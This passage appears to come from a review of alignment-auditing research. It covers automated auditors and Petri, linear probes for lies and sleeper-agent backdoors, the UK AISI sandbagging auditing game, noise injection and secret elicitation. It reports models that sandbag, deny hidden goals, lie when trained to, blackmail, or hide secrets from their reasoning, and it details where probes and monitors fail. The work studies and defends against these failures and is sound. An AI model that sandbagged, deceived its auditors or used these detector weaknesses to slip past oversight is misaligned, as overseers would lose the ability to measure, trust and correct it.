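Boyer also notes that the investigator did far worse when its interpretability tools drew on data from pretraining, finetuning and reinforcement learning combined. Some of its success may therefore have come from having less data to search. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the same game it used for testing, so even the 13% may be too high for an unfamiliar case.

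The other two agents faced ten different behaviours, which the researchers had planted through standing instructions rather than training. According to Boyer, the red-teaming agent tried each of 255 starting ideas twice and kept the 60 most concerning conversations, which a person then had to review. It sometimes uncovered a behaviour by extracting the model's instructions, a shortcut that would not exist for behaviour learned in training.

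Boyer names three behaviours for which the evaluation agent failed to build a good test: self-promotion, writing code to pass specific tests without solving the problem, and sandbagging on research. A chat-only version of the investigator, run 50 times on each behaviour, also missed the last two. Both can look like ordinary mediocre work, which also made Astra's sandbagging hard for OpenAI's monitors to detect.

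Anthropic also used the agents on models with no planted faults. In Claude Opus 4, the red-teaming agent found that conversations tend to drift towards mystical themes, which Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The investigator found that production models would generate harmful content, but by Boyer's account it missed subtler behaviour such as blackmail and taking too much initiative. These results are closer to those of a real audit than the 42% result is, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them.

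### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, a general tool for behavioural audits, in October 2025. Its first trial, on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions, elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025).

To use Petri, a researcher describes a situation to explore. An auditor model turns the description into a scenario, talks to the target model over many turns, and simulates the results of any tools the target tries to use. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript against a fixed list of criteria. Petri is a black-box tool, so it cannot search training data or activations, the two methods that mattered most in the hidden-objective game.

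Its main weakness is that the target may recognise an invented scenario as a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures against this and added 70 scenarios. Version 3 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the non-profit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to Anthropic, the new version lets users change the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish tests the model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now lists more than 170 built-in starting instructions.

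The saboteur audit used Anthropic's internal version of Petri. Treutlein and colleagues caution that Petri's scores are useful only for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on an arbitrary mix of deliberately difficult prompts. A score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

### From one known objective to unknown ones

The auditors in the hidden-objective game knew that something was wrong with the model, and later learned one of its 52 symptoms. An auditor of a new model has neither advantage. Three of the four teams succeeded, but even if they had been identical repeats of one experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model. AuditBench later extended this kind of comparison to 56 models.

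A detection rate also determines how reassuring a clean audit should be. Let π be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a hidden objective, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

P(hidden objective | nothing found) = π(1 − D) / (π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F))

Suppose that π is 10% and that the audit never accuses a harmless model. A clean result then lowers the chance from 10% to 2.7% at the human teams' success rate of 75%, to about 6% at the pooled investigators' 42%, and to about 9% at a single investigator's 13%. All three rates come from one planted objective in a model whose training data explained that objective. If auditors are worse at finding natural objectives, a clean result lowers the chance by even less.

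The game doesn't give us a value for F, because no team received a harmless model. The saboteur audit included two harmless models, and the auditor put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each. But he saw warning signs that he would have followed up in a real audit. In one transcript, a harmless model acting as a monitor gave a clearly false and misleading report.

Automated auditors can also learn to make false accusations. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for producing transcripts that a judge found concerning, then for identifying behaviour planted in the target's instructions. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations instead, which was more robust, but they still had to include harmless models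 in the training to keep false positives low.

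## Linear probes for lies and deception

The model in the hidden-objective game gave false explanations when auditors asked about its odd behaviour. If auditors could tell from a model's activations whether such an answer was a lie, they could ask the model about its goals and check the reply. Most attempts to build such a lie detector use probes, and researchers build probes for sandbagging and reward hacking in much the same way.

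### How a probe works

A researcher starts with labelled examples, some in which the model is honest and some in which it is not, and runs them through the model. At a chosen layer, each token gives a vector of activations h. The researcher then looks for a direction w that separates the two groups. One way is to average the dishonest activations and subtract the average of the honest ones. Another is logistic regression, which picks the w that best predicts the labels. The probe's score for one token is:

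score = w · h + b

The product w · h is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the constant b shifts every score by the same amount. A response's score is usually the average of its tokens' scores.

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two honest examples give (1, 3) and (2, 4), and two dishonest ones give (4, 2) and (5, 3). The group averages are (1.5, 3.5) and (4.5, 2.5), so subtracting gives w = (3, −1). With b = −6, a point halfway between the averages scores zero. A new response of three tokens then scores as follows:

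| Token | h | w · h + b |
|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 1) | 12 − 1 − 6 = 5 |
| Second | (3, 2) | 9 − 2 − 6 = 1 |
| Third | (2, 3) | 6 − 3 − 6 = −3 |

The average is 1. To decide whether that is high, the researcher scores, say, 100 ordinary conversations. If the two highest averages are 2.1 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.9 flags one of the 100 conversations and also flags the new response. The false positive rate is then 1%, but only for conversations that resemble those 100.

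### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic had an early success using probes on its "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They took w to be the difference between the two texts' activations at the last token, in a middle layer. They then scored coding questions before the model began to answer. The probe separated questions that would trigger the sabotage from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither of the texts used to build it mentioned code or a year.

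The probe detected more than the date. Questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year, got similar scores for 2023 and 2024. In a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, the method found no separation.

Other checks made the result less impressive. Probes built from questions that had nothing to do with danger but had an obvious true answer reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. They found that much of the variation in the model's middle-layer activations on coding questions came from whether it was about to insert a security hole, which is why many different directions could separate the two cases.

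Anthropic suspects that the backdoor training may have produced this large signal. That training taught the model to switch between two behaviours on a single cue, and a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might have no such switch. It is also unclear whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone strategically or has only learned a reflex, a question that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

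### Probes for prompted lies

In the 2025 paper *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used probes to detect lies rather than backdoors, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the method at UK AISI and describe it in *Did you lie?* (2026). Each training text is a short factual statement that follows an instruction telling the model to be honest or deceptive. The statement is cut off five words before its end, and the probe is trained on the last five remaining tokens. The threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary answers to everyday requests.

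One of the tests was a collection of role-plays in which the model lies. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives the probe's reported AUROC on these role-plays as 0.964. Another test, which Smith and colleagues describe, was a simulated trading firm where the model plays a trading bot and receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its manager asks whether it had inside information.

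The best-known result from the Apollo paper is a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The paper's method averages the token scores in each ordinary conversation and sets the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the conversations and set the threshold so that 1% of the individual scores exceeded it, which gives long conversations more weight. With the threshold set as the paper describes, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, and the original false positive rate above 1%.

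The probe also did worse on another model. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic used the same method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and got an AUROC of 0.696 on the role-plays. Training and testing on only the last token of each response raised this to 0.816, still well below the Apollo result.

### Lies learned in training

When a model is instructed to lie, the conversation contains evidence of the lie that would be missing in an audit of a model with a hidden goal. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 test set for lie detectors by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes both lies that models were prompted to tell and lies they were trained to tell. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes and classifiers based on a model's answers to follow-up questions both had near-chance accuracy in many of its settings.

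Wang and colleagues compared methods in five settings. In two, the prompt leads a released Claude model to lie, either by playing a role that calls for a lie or by giving a wrong answer to someone who seems to want to do harm. The other three use specially trained models. One does maths badly unless it sees a password, one obeys encoded instructions but denies knowing about them, and one is the model from the hidden-objective game. Probes did poorly on the role-plays and generalised badly to the hidden-objective model's lies, so the researchers dropped them without trying the remaining settings. They caution that more work might have improved the probes, and that probes have helped in audits that targeted something other than honesty.

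The most careful comparison of prompted and trained lies comes from Cooney and colleagues. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, a habit of inventing citations, or deliberate underperformance in maths. Each model mentions the secret in its chain of thought but denies it when asked. The researchers compared the Apollo probe with a probe of their own, Did-You-Lie, which reads the activations at the model's yes or no to the question whether it has just lied. A third detector works from the probabilities of yes and no in reply to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the true negative rate, so guessing gives 0.5. The medians were:

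| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On lies that a model was trained to tell, the Apollo probe still scores the lie higher than the honest answer in about three pairs out of four. But a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer falls between the scores for lies and those for honest answers, so the probe's classifications are almost useless. An auditor without known examples of the model lying cannot easily find a better threshold.

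The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary model the gender secret through instructions instead of training, the Apollo probe also did badly, so it may not suit this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so its drop on the trained version probably comes from the training.

Prompted lies are no harder to detect in larger models. Across 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors improved as the models became more capable. Nobody has yet shown the same for lies that models have been trained to tell.

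### Wider training data

Several studies from 2026 trace these failures to narrow training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks performed worse when the text changed. Training on varied writing styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98 on styles that were not in the training data.

Examples that vary in style don't necessarily cover different types of deception, though. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the differences in their performance to the system prompts in their training data. The best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results. In synthetic data, a targeted probe often helped when the type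 of deception was known in advance, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault doesn't know the type.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found the same problem in a more powerful kind of detector. They finetuned whole models to answer whether they had lied, rather than fitting a linear probe. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie that appeared in the training, but only to 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, and more varied training data did not help. Detectors trained on other lies missed nearly all sandbagging, with one exception. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess. In both cases the model pretends to be less able than it is, and the researchers concluded that surface similarity between lies predicted a detector's success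 better than their categories of lie did.

### Probes against a model that reads the transcript

A language model can also judge a transcript from its text alone. Wang and colleagues showed each model its own transcripts and asked whether they contained false statements. This method reached an average AUROC of 0.82 over the five settings, and finetuning the models on examples of honesty raised this to 0.88. The method worked even on models trained to lie, because they had not learned to defend their lies when judging a transcript as an outsider. On ordinary requests, most of these classifiers flagged around 5% of responses, some of which contained errors.

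Hopkins and colleagues found that reading works better with larger models. Qwen3-235B, an open model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves.

In the UK AISI tests, a judge model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 in balanced accuracy on the trained lies, better than any probe. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only models and responses in which the secret appears in the reasoning, which favoured the judge. The judge would lose that advantage with a model like Astra, which can leave such secrets out of its reasoning.

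Newer results in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) favour probes. The researchers built a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, which they say is the largest of its kind. Their most powerful probe is a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, that reads six of the model's layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. They tested their probes on AI agents that were given an ordinary task and, in some runs, were also told to carry out a hidden one. After every action they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "no" and "yes".

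| Test | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (14 scenarios) | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena (628 main tasks) | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The margins are small, and the text monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, so the result does not show that probes beat a monitor that can read the chain of thought. The probes' larger advantage is that they use orders of magnitude less compute. In BashArena, broader questions raised false alarms in long runs, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, which an auditor may not know to ask about.

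A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained a linear probe to detect false statements by agents, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. The probe detected 56.8% of the bad runs at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the same text afterwards. The probe is therefore closer to a lightweight transcript classifier than to a test of the agent's own internal representations.

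### Falsehood, intent and talk about deception

A probe that separates honest from dishonest examples may have learned any of several differences between them. It may track falsehood, meaning that the model states something it believes to be untrue. It may track an intent to make someone believe something untrue. Or it may respond to talk about deception, such as an instruction to lie or a conversation about fraud. In most training data these occur together, but they can come apart:

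| Case | Model states a falsehood | Intent to mislead | Talk about deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Toronto as the capital of France because the user asked for a wrong answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions only true facts, chosen to mislead | No | Yes | No |
| Translates a liar's words | No | No | Yes |
| Denies a hidden goal, with no instruction to lie | Yes | Perhaps | No |

*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tests the Apollo probes on harmless cases. In some, the user asks for sarcasm or for wrong answers only. In others, the model plays an ignorant medieval peasant, or recites or translates a deceptive line. The probes often produced high false positive rates, which suggests that they respond partly to wording and framing.

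Training on instructions makes this confusion hard to avoid. If half the examples follow an honest instruction and half a deceptive one, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the share of cases in which the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied":

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 10% of the time under the honest instruction and 70% under the deceptive one, the instruction labels and the lie labels agree in 80% of cases. If it always obeys, they agree completely, and the training data cannot show whether the probe has learned to detect the instruction or the lie. To separate the two, the researchers inserted responses that made no claim about the matter in question and so contained no lie. The probes still distinguished responses that followed the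 honest instruction from those that followed the deceptive one. On the model's own responses, they did not rank actual lies consistently.

One possible fix is to choose training examples meant to stop the probe from relying on whether an answer is likely or whether it obeys the user. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) proposes training a probe on elementary facts, with answers that conflict with the instruction.

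### Why reliable labels are scarce

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They think the main obstacle is a lack of test examples that researchers can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.

Some apparent deception may be only a reflex. A model finetuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to vary what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

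Role-play may also be mistaken for lying in MASK, the benchmark behind many of these tests. In one example, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a thriller scene that included a description of its own rigid posture. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but an author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying to the reader. Most of the models that the researchers tried rated such prompts as much less likely to occur in real use than a comparison set of prompts from real users.

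A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. A benchmark that compares Gemini's answers with the facts would count its claim to be Qwen as a lie, even though Gemini may have believed it.

The doubts have practical consequences. Hopkins and colleagues first labeled an answer a lie if it contradicted what the model had said in a neutral setting, but about 25% of these labels changed when a judge model reviewed them with full information.

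### Attempts to get around the problem

Many researchers have settled for detecting falsehoods the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. Smith and colleagues accept that this is easier and would cover any strategic deception that involves a false statement. But it still requires knowing what the model believes, and it leaves out true statements meant to mislead. Wang and colleagues use a broad version, which counts a model as lying if it generally knows the truth but is momentarily confused. In such a case, the activations may contain no active sign of deception, so even a working probe could miss it.

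Cooney and colleagues used the chain of thought as evidence of what a model believes. They doubted that earlier model organisms held the beliefs their supposed lies contradicted, and when they examined seven families of such models, they found limited evidence of belief for most of them. They also tested their own models for belief outside the written reasoning. A model that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, even if no one mentions gender. Their models acted on the planted gender in 60% of such cases for one base model and 78% for the other. This is decent evidence of belief, but selecting lies by their chain of thought still leaves out any lie that never appears in the reasoning. Smith and colleagues had warned that labels of this kind cannot show whether a detector responds to deception in general or only to deception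 the model puts into words.

Researchers could study natural behaviour instead of training models to lie. This avoids artificial prompts, but a false claim by a coding agent may be a mistake, a habit that training rewarded or a plan, and there is often no clear way to tell which. Alternatively, researchers could train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also detects strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether this works without confirmed cases of strategic deception, though they do not claim that it will fail.

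Hollinsworth and colleagues offer the best partial test so far. Half of their training examples are honest. In the other half, the false statement usually contradicts something earlier in the same conversation, such as the result of a tool call, so labelling it requires no theory about the model's hidden beliefs. They estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong, although this figure relies on another AI model's judgements. They also tested the probes on the kind of models on which the UK AISI probes had failed. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so no one could have identified the lie from the text alone. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5%, detecting 94% of the false denials at a 3% false positive rate.

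This is strong evidence that probes don't only react to talk about deception. But because the two models also differ in their training, this probe may be detecting some other trace of the planted goal, such as the model's familiarity with the topic, rather than the falsehood. If an auditor asks a model about 200 possible goals, and the model has one of them but denies them all, a probe with a 3% false positive rate would probably catch the lie but also flag about six honest denials.

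## Deliberate underperformance: the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Lie detectors evaluate statements, but a model can underperform on a test without saying anything false. For example, it can fail a hacking exercise by repeating commands that don't work. As with Astra's instructed sandbagging, a bad result looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or held back, and the auditor usually has no independent measure of its ability. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so if a model sandbags on these tests, they could release it with too few.

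*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one group of researchers planted sandbagging in some models and another group tried to find it. UK AISI ran it with Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Unlike the hidden-objective game, this one included harmless models, so it also shows how often the auditors falsely accused them.

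### How the game worked

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of similar size had to judge which ones were sandbagging and on which tests, and to give a probability for each judgement. After a trial game with easy models, the teams played a final game with these five:

- Cedar, a sandbagger, underperformed broadly.
- Oak, a sandbagger, underperformed only on hacking puzzles. It also overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions.
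- Baobab, a benign model, had the same two oddities as Oak.
- Maple, a benign model, occasionally switched to Chinese, Greek or Arabic while reasoning.
- Yew, a benign model, was a small model padded with layers that do nothing, so it looked large but performed like a small one.

The red team had trained Cedar and Oak to perform like weaker models unless the prompt contained a secret cue. The cue made it possible to prove that the ability was still there. The rules required a sandbagger to score at least ten percentage points higher with the cue than without it on at least one test, and a benign model to score no more than five points below the model it was made from. Because the red team trained the underperformance in directly, neither sandbagger had to plan it in its chain of thought. The game therefore represents a dishonest developer well, but perhaps not a model that decides for itself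 to sandbag and has to work out how.

The blue team received the models' weights and test transcripts, along with a small reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, that it knew to be benign. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second, it had 80 more and could train them on a few correct demonstrations. It did not learn its first-phase results before the second phase began. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, with evidence that a referee could follow.

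### The scores

The blue team lost both phases. Its overall probabilities of sandbagging were:

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

It classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. In each phase it detected one of the two sandbaggers. It wrongly flagged all three benign models in phase one and two of them in phase two.

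Taylor and colleagues describe the first result as worse than random and the second as worse than chance. Both scores are below the 2.5 models that coin flips would get right on average, and below the three that calling every model benign would get right. But coin flips would also get one or none right about 19% of the time, and two or fewer half the time, so the scores don't prove that the methods were worse than guessing.

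The totals also make the individual verdicts look more reliable than they are. The one correct verdict in phase one, on Oak, rested partly on a false alarm. The blue team was 75% sure that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking puzzles, which was right, but 92% sure that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, which was wrong. In phase two, the blue team gave Maple and Oak the same 49% probability, which counted as a success for Maple and a failure for Oak. The researchers also think the blue team exaggerated its probabilities to meet the conditions for winning.

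In the trial game, the blue team had judged four of five models correctly and accused no benign model of sandbagging. One of the sandbagging models had been trained on the answers of a model instructed to fail, and it made mistakes that looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The benign models had no planted oddities. The researchers conclude that these differences made the trial models much easier to judge than those in the final game. Only one member of the blue team played in both games. The game can expose weaknesses in a method, but one blue team and ten models in all are too small a sample to provide a reliable detection rate.

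### Reading transcripts and changing the prompt

In phase one, the blue team relied mainly on the models' outputs, reading transcripts by hand and with automated tools. The tools had caught 84% of cases in a check on models instructed to sandbag. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar, because its errors were the kind a weaker model would make. The team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

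The tools also found suspicious patterns in harmless models. An investigator agent took Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on the GPQA science questions as a sign that the model had aimed for a middling score. The blue team was suspicious of Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, and they had expected a model of that size to do better. Yew was functionally identical to the reference model, which the team knew to be harmless.

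One alarming find was real but unrelated to sandbagging. In one of 3,200 tic-tac-toe transcripts, Maple played a character called Stein who threatened to escape and hunt down his captor. The red team had not planted this behaviour and did not know about it. The researchers suggest it may have been a side effect of training the model to mix languages.

The blue team based most of its phase-one predictions on how models responded to different system prompts, the instructions given to a model before a conversation. It tried sixteen, including psalms and orders to do badly, on the theory that only a sandbagger would improve with a prompt that offered no help. But benign models often improved at least as much as sandbaggers. An analysis after the game found no significant difference in average gains between tasks where models were sandbagging and tasks where they were not. Prompting became informative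 only when the researchers compared each model with the original it was made from, but auditors rarely have an equally capable model that is known to be honest.

Output patterns may still expose cruder sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that when Llama-3-8B was told to sandbag on multiple-choice questions, it answered E or F 58% of the time. An auditor can check for this pattern without a chain of thought. A model that imitates a weaker model closely enough, as Cedar did, might not show it.

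When a model does reason its way to a bad answer, its chain of thought can reveal that the underperformance was deliberate. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 cases of sandbagging caused by prompts. The written reasoning almost always showed the decision to underperform, and replacing that reasoning restored the correct answer. Both models tested were much older than Astra.

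### Probes

The blue team also built linear probes for deception, following the Apollo method. They gave clearly raised scores on Cedar across many tests and on no other model so consistently. Taylor and colleagues judge that relying on them would have led to somewhat better predictions. The blue team didn't trust them enough to do so, and it had reasons:

- Double negatives and repeated options set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. The blue team could see this happening but had no clean way to correct for it.
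- On Oak, the probe scores did not rise even when the blue team told the model to sandbag, so the team rightly disregarded them.
- Maple's scores looked high only because the blue team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The effect vanished with a larger and more varied set.

After the game, the researchers trained probes on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty. These probes also gave some signal on Cedar and none on Oak.

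Later work gives another reason for caution. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, finetuned small models to fail school maths problems when the prompt mentioned an audit. A probe separated one of these models from its original version perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but it had learned to detect finetuning itself, so it also flagged 99% of examples from models with harmless finetuning.

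Training the probe to tell sandbaggers from harmless finetuned models solved the problem only within a single training run. Soopal and colleagues tested such probes on runs left out of the training. The probes met a standard set in advance (an AUROC of at least 0.9 with at most 10% false positives) in one of five cases, or two of five with more varied harmless examples. An auditor of a new model faces this harder task, since the probe will not have been trained on that model's run.

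### Training on one correct demonstration

In phase two, the blue team took a question that a model usually got wrong and a transcript of Claude Opus solving it. It finetuned the model on that single transcript many times over, tested it at several points along the way and kept the best result. The table gives some of the accuracies, including several that the researchers measured only after the game:

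| Model and test | Before | With the secret cue | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning problems | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, hacking puzzles | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Oak, hacking puzzles | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Baobab (benign), GPQA | 55% | – | 65% |
| Baobab (benign), tic-tac-toe | 28% | – | 98% |
| Maple (benign), tic-tac-toe | 5% | – | 59% |

One worked example can't teach a model much science or hacking, so a large gain on other questions must come mainly from ability the model already had. Cedar had kept the larger model's skills but learned a habit of answering like a smaller one, and the training needed only to break that habit. On every test, it raised Cedar's accuracy at least as much as the secret cue did, which convinced the blue team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking puzzles, which would probably have exposed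 Oak too.

This is a poor test of intent because benign models also gained. Based on the published figures, an auditor who flagged every model that gained ten points or more on any test would have caught both sandbaggers, but would also have wrongly flagged Baobab and Maple. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Excluding that test would have cleared Maple but not Baobab.

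A gain after training shows that a model had ability it was not using, but the reason may be innocent, such as wrongly formatted tool calls or earlier finetuning that made the model slightly worse. Even Oak's gain was mostly of this kind, since it improved by 36 points and the secret cue unlocked only 13.

*Propensities Please* (2026) tests willingness to sandbag more directly. The model takes a harmless data-analysis test, but the prompt claims that models with high scores will be judged capable of falsifying research and have that ability removed. Deliberately scoring low would show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not that it has sandbagged on any other test.

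### When training fails to recover the ability

The method needs correct demonstrations of the task being tested. Training Cedar on a GPQA answer also raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged broadly. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its score on the puzzles, so the blue team wrongly cleared it. The team also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had recovered hidden ability in earlier studies, but this raised no scores here.

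The demonstrations must also match the conditions under which the model underperforms. Soopal and colleagues trained one of their sandbagging models on 50 correct maths solutions without the audit marker in the prompt. Its accuracy with the marker present went from 4% to 1%. The model already solved such problems when the marker was absent, so there was little for the training to correct. Matching the conditions was easier for the blue team in the UK AISI game, because Cedar and Oak underperformed by default.

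Open-ended work such as research may have no reliably correct answer to demonstrate. Finetuning a reasoning model on another model's transcripts could also disrupt its own way of reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it can only reward good performance that occurs, so a model that consistently underperforms may leave it nothing to reinforce. A model might also perform well whenever it suspects it is in training and sandbag elsewhere. Cedar and Oak had learned a fixed habit and did none of this, so their quick recovery may make the method look more effective than it would be against a model with a reason to resist.

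### Adding noise to the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that needs no demonstrations. The auditor adds small random numbers to the model's weights and repeats the evaluation. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever suppresses the right answers before it damages the ability to find them, so the score can rise. In the paper's experiments, adding noise once usually raised a sandbagging model's score by more than the largest increase seen in the same model when it was trying.

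Taylor and colleagues applied a version of this test to Cedar and Oak after the game, when they knew the answers. They measured:

improvement ratio = highest accuracy in any run with noise / average accuracy without noise

A model that scores 40% without noise and 44% in its best noisy run has a ratio of 1.10. Luck alone can push the ratio above 1, because it uses the best of many noisy runs. For models instructed to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. For Cedar and Oak it averaged 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlap too much to tell from the ratio whether a model is sandbagging on a particular task.

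The ratio also correlated (0.74) with how far a model's performance had fallen below the original model's, and the pattern was much the same with or without the secret cue. Noise therefore seems to reveal unused ability in general, as training does, but gives little evidence of why the ability went unused. The method also needs many repeated runs, which take a lot of compute for long agent tasks.

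Some researchers are trying more targeted changes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) intervenes on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) looks for the mechanism behind planted sandbagging, so that auditors can design interventions that bring out the hidden ability. It warns that the same knowledge could help someone train sandbagging that resists those interventions.

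### Advice to developers

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers try to remove possible sandbagging before they measure dangerous capabilities, by training the model on correct demonstrations of the tests themselves. Benign models improve too, but this isn't a problem here because the developer wants to know what the model can do. If an honest model had been underperforming, its higher score is more accurate.

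The researchers advise developers to investigate first how practical the training is, and they call for research into whether it works against models that resist. They would use white-box methods as a second layer of defence once these become more reliable. Detection would still matter even if the training always worked, because a developer that removed sandbagging without recognising it would not learn that its model had been trying to deceive it.

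## Models that keep secrets: reading activations and comparing a model with its earlier version

Secret elicitation tries to extract knowledge that a model uses but denies having, whereas a sandbagging model has an ability it doesn't use. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted three such secrets in models and compared black-box and white-box methods for extracting them. Several later studies used the same models.

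### Three planted secrets

- Secret word: the model plays a guessing game. It gives hints about one word, such as "gold", but never states it. The word appears nowhere in the prompt or the training data, so during training the model had to infer it from example hints.
- Encoded instruction: the prompt contains an ordinary question and a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The model follows both, for instance by answering in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal the second.
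- User's gender: the model answers as if every user were a woman or, in another version, a man. Asked how much iron the user needs, the first version gives the amount recommended for most women under 50. Asked for the user's gender, it says it cannot tell.

The researchers built the first and third from Google's Gemma 2 9B and the second from Llama 3.3 70B. To avoid the artificial traces that narrow finetuning leaves, they mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data. In an earlier draft, they skipped this step for the two Gemma models, and white-box techniques were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word.

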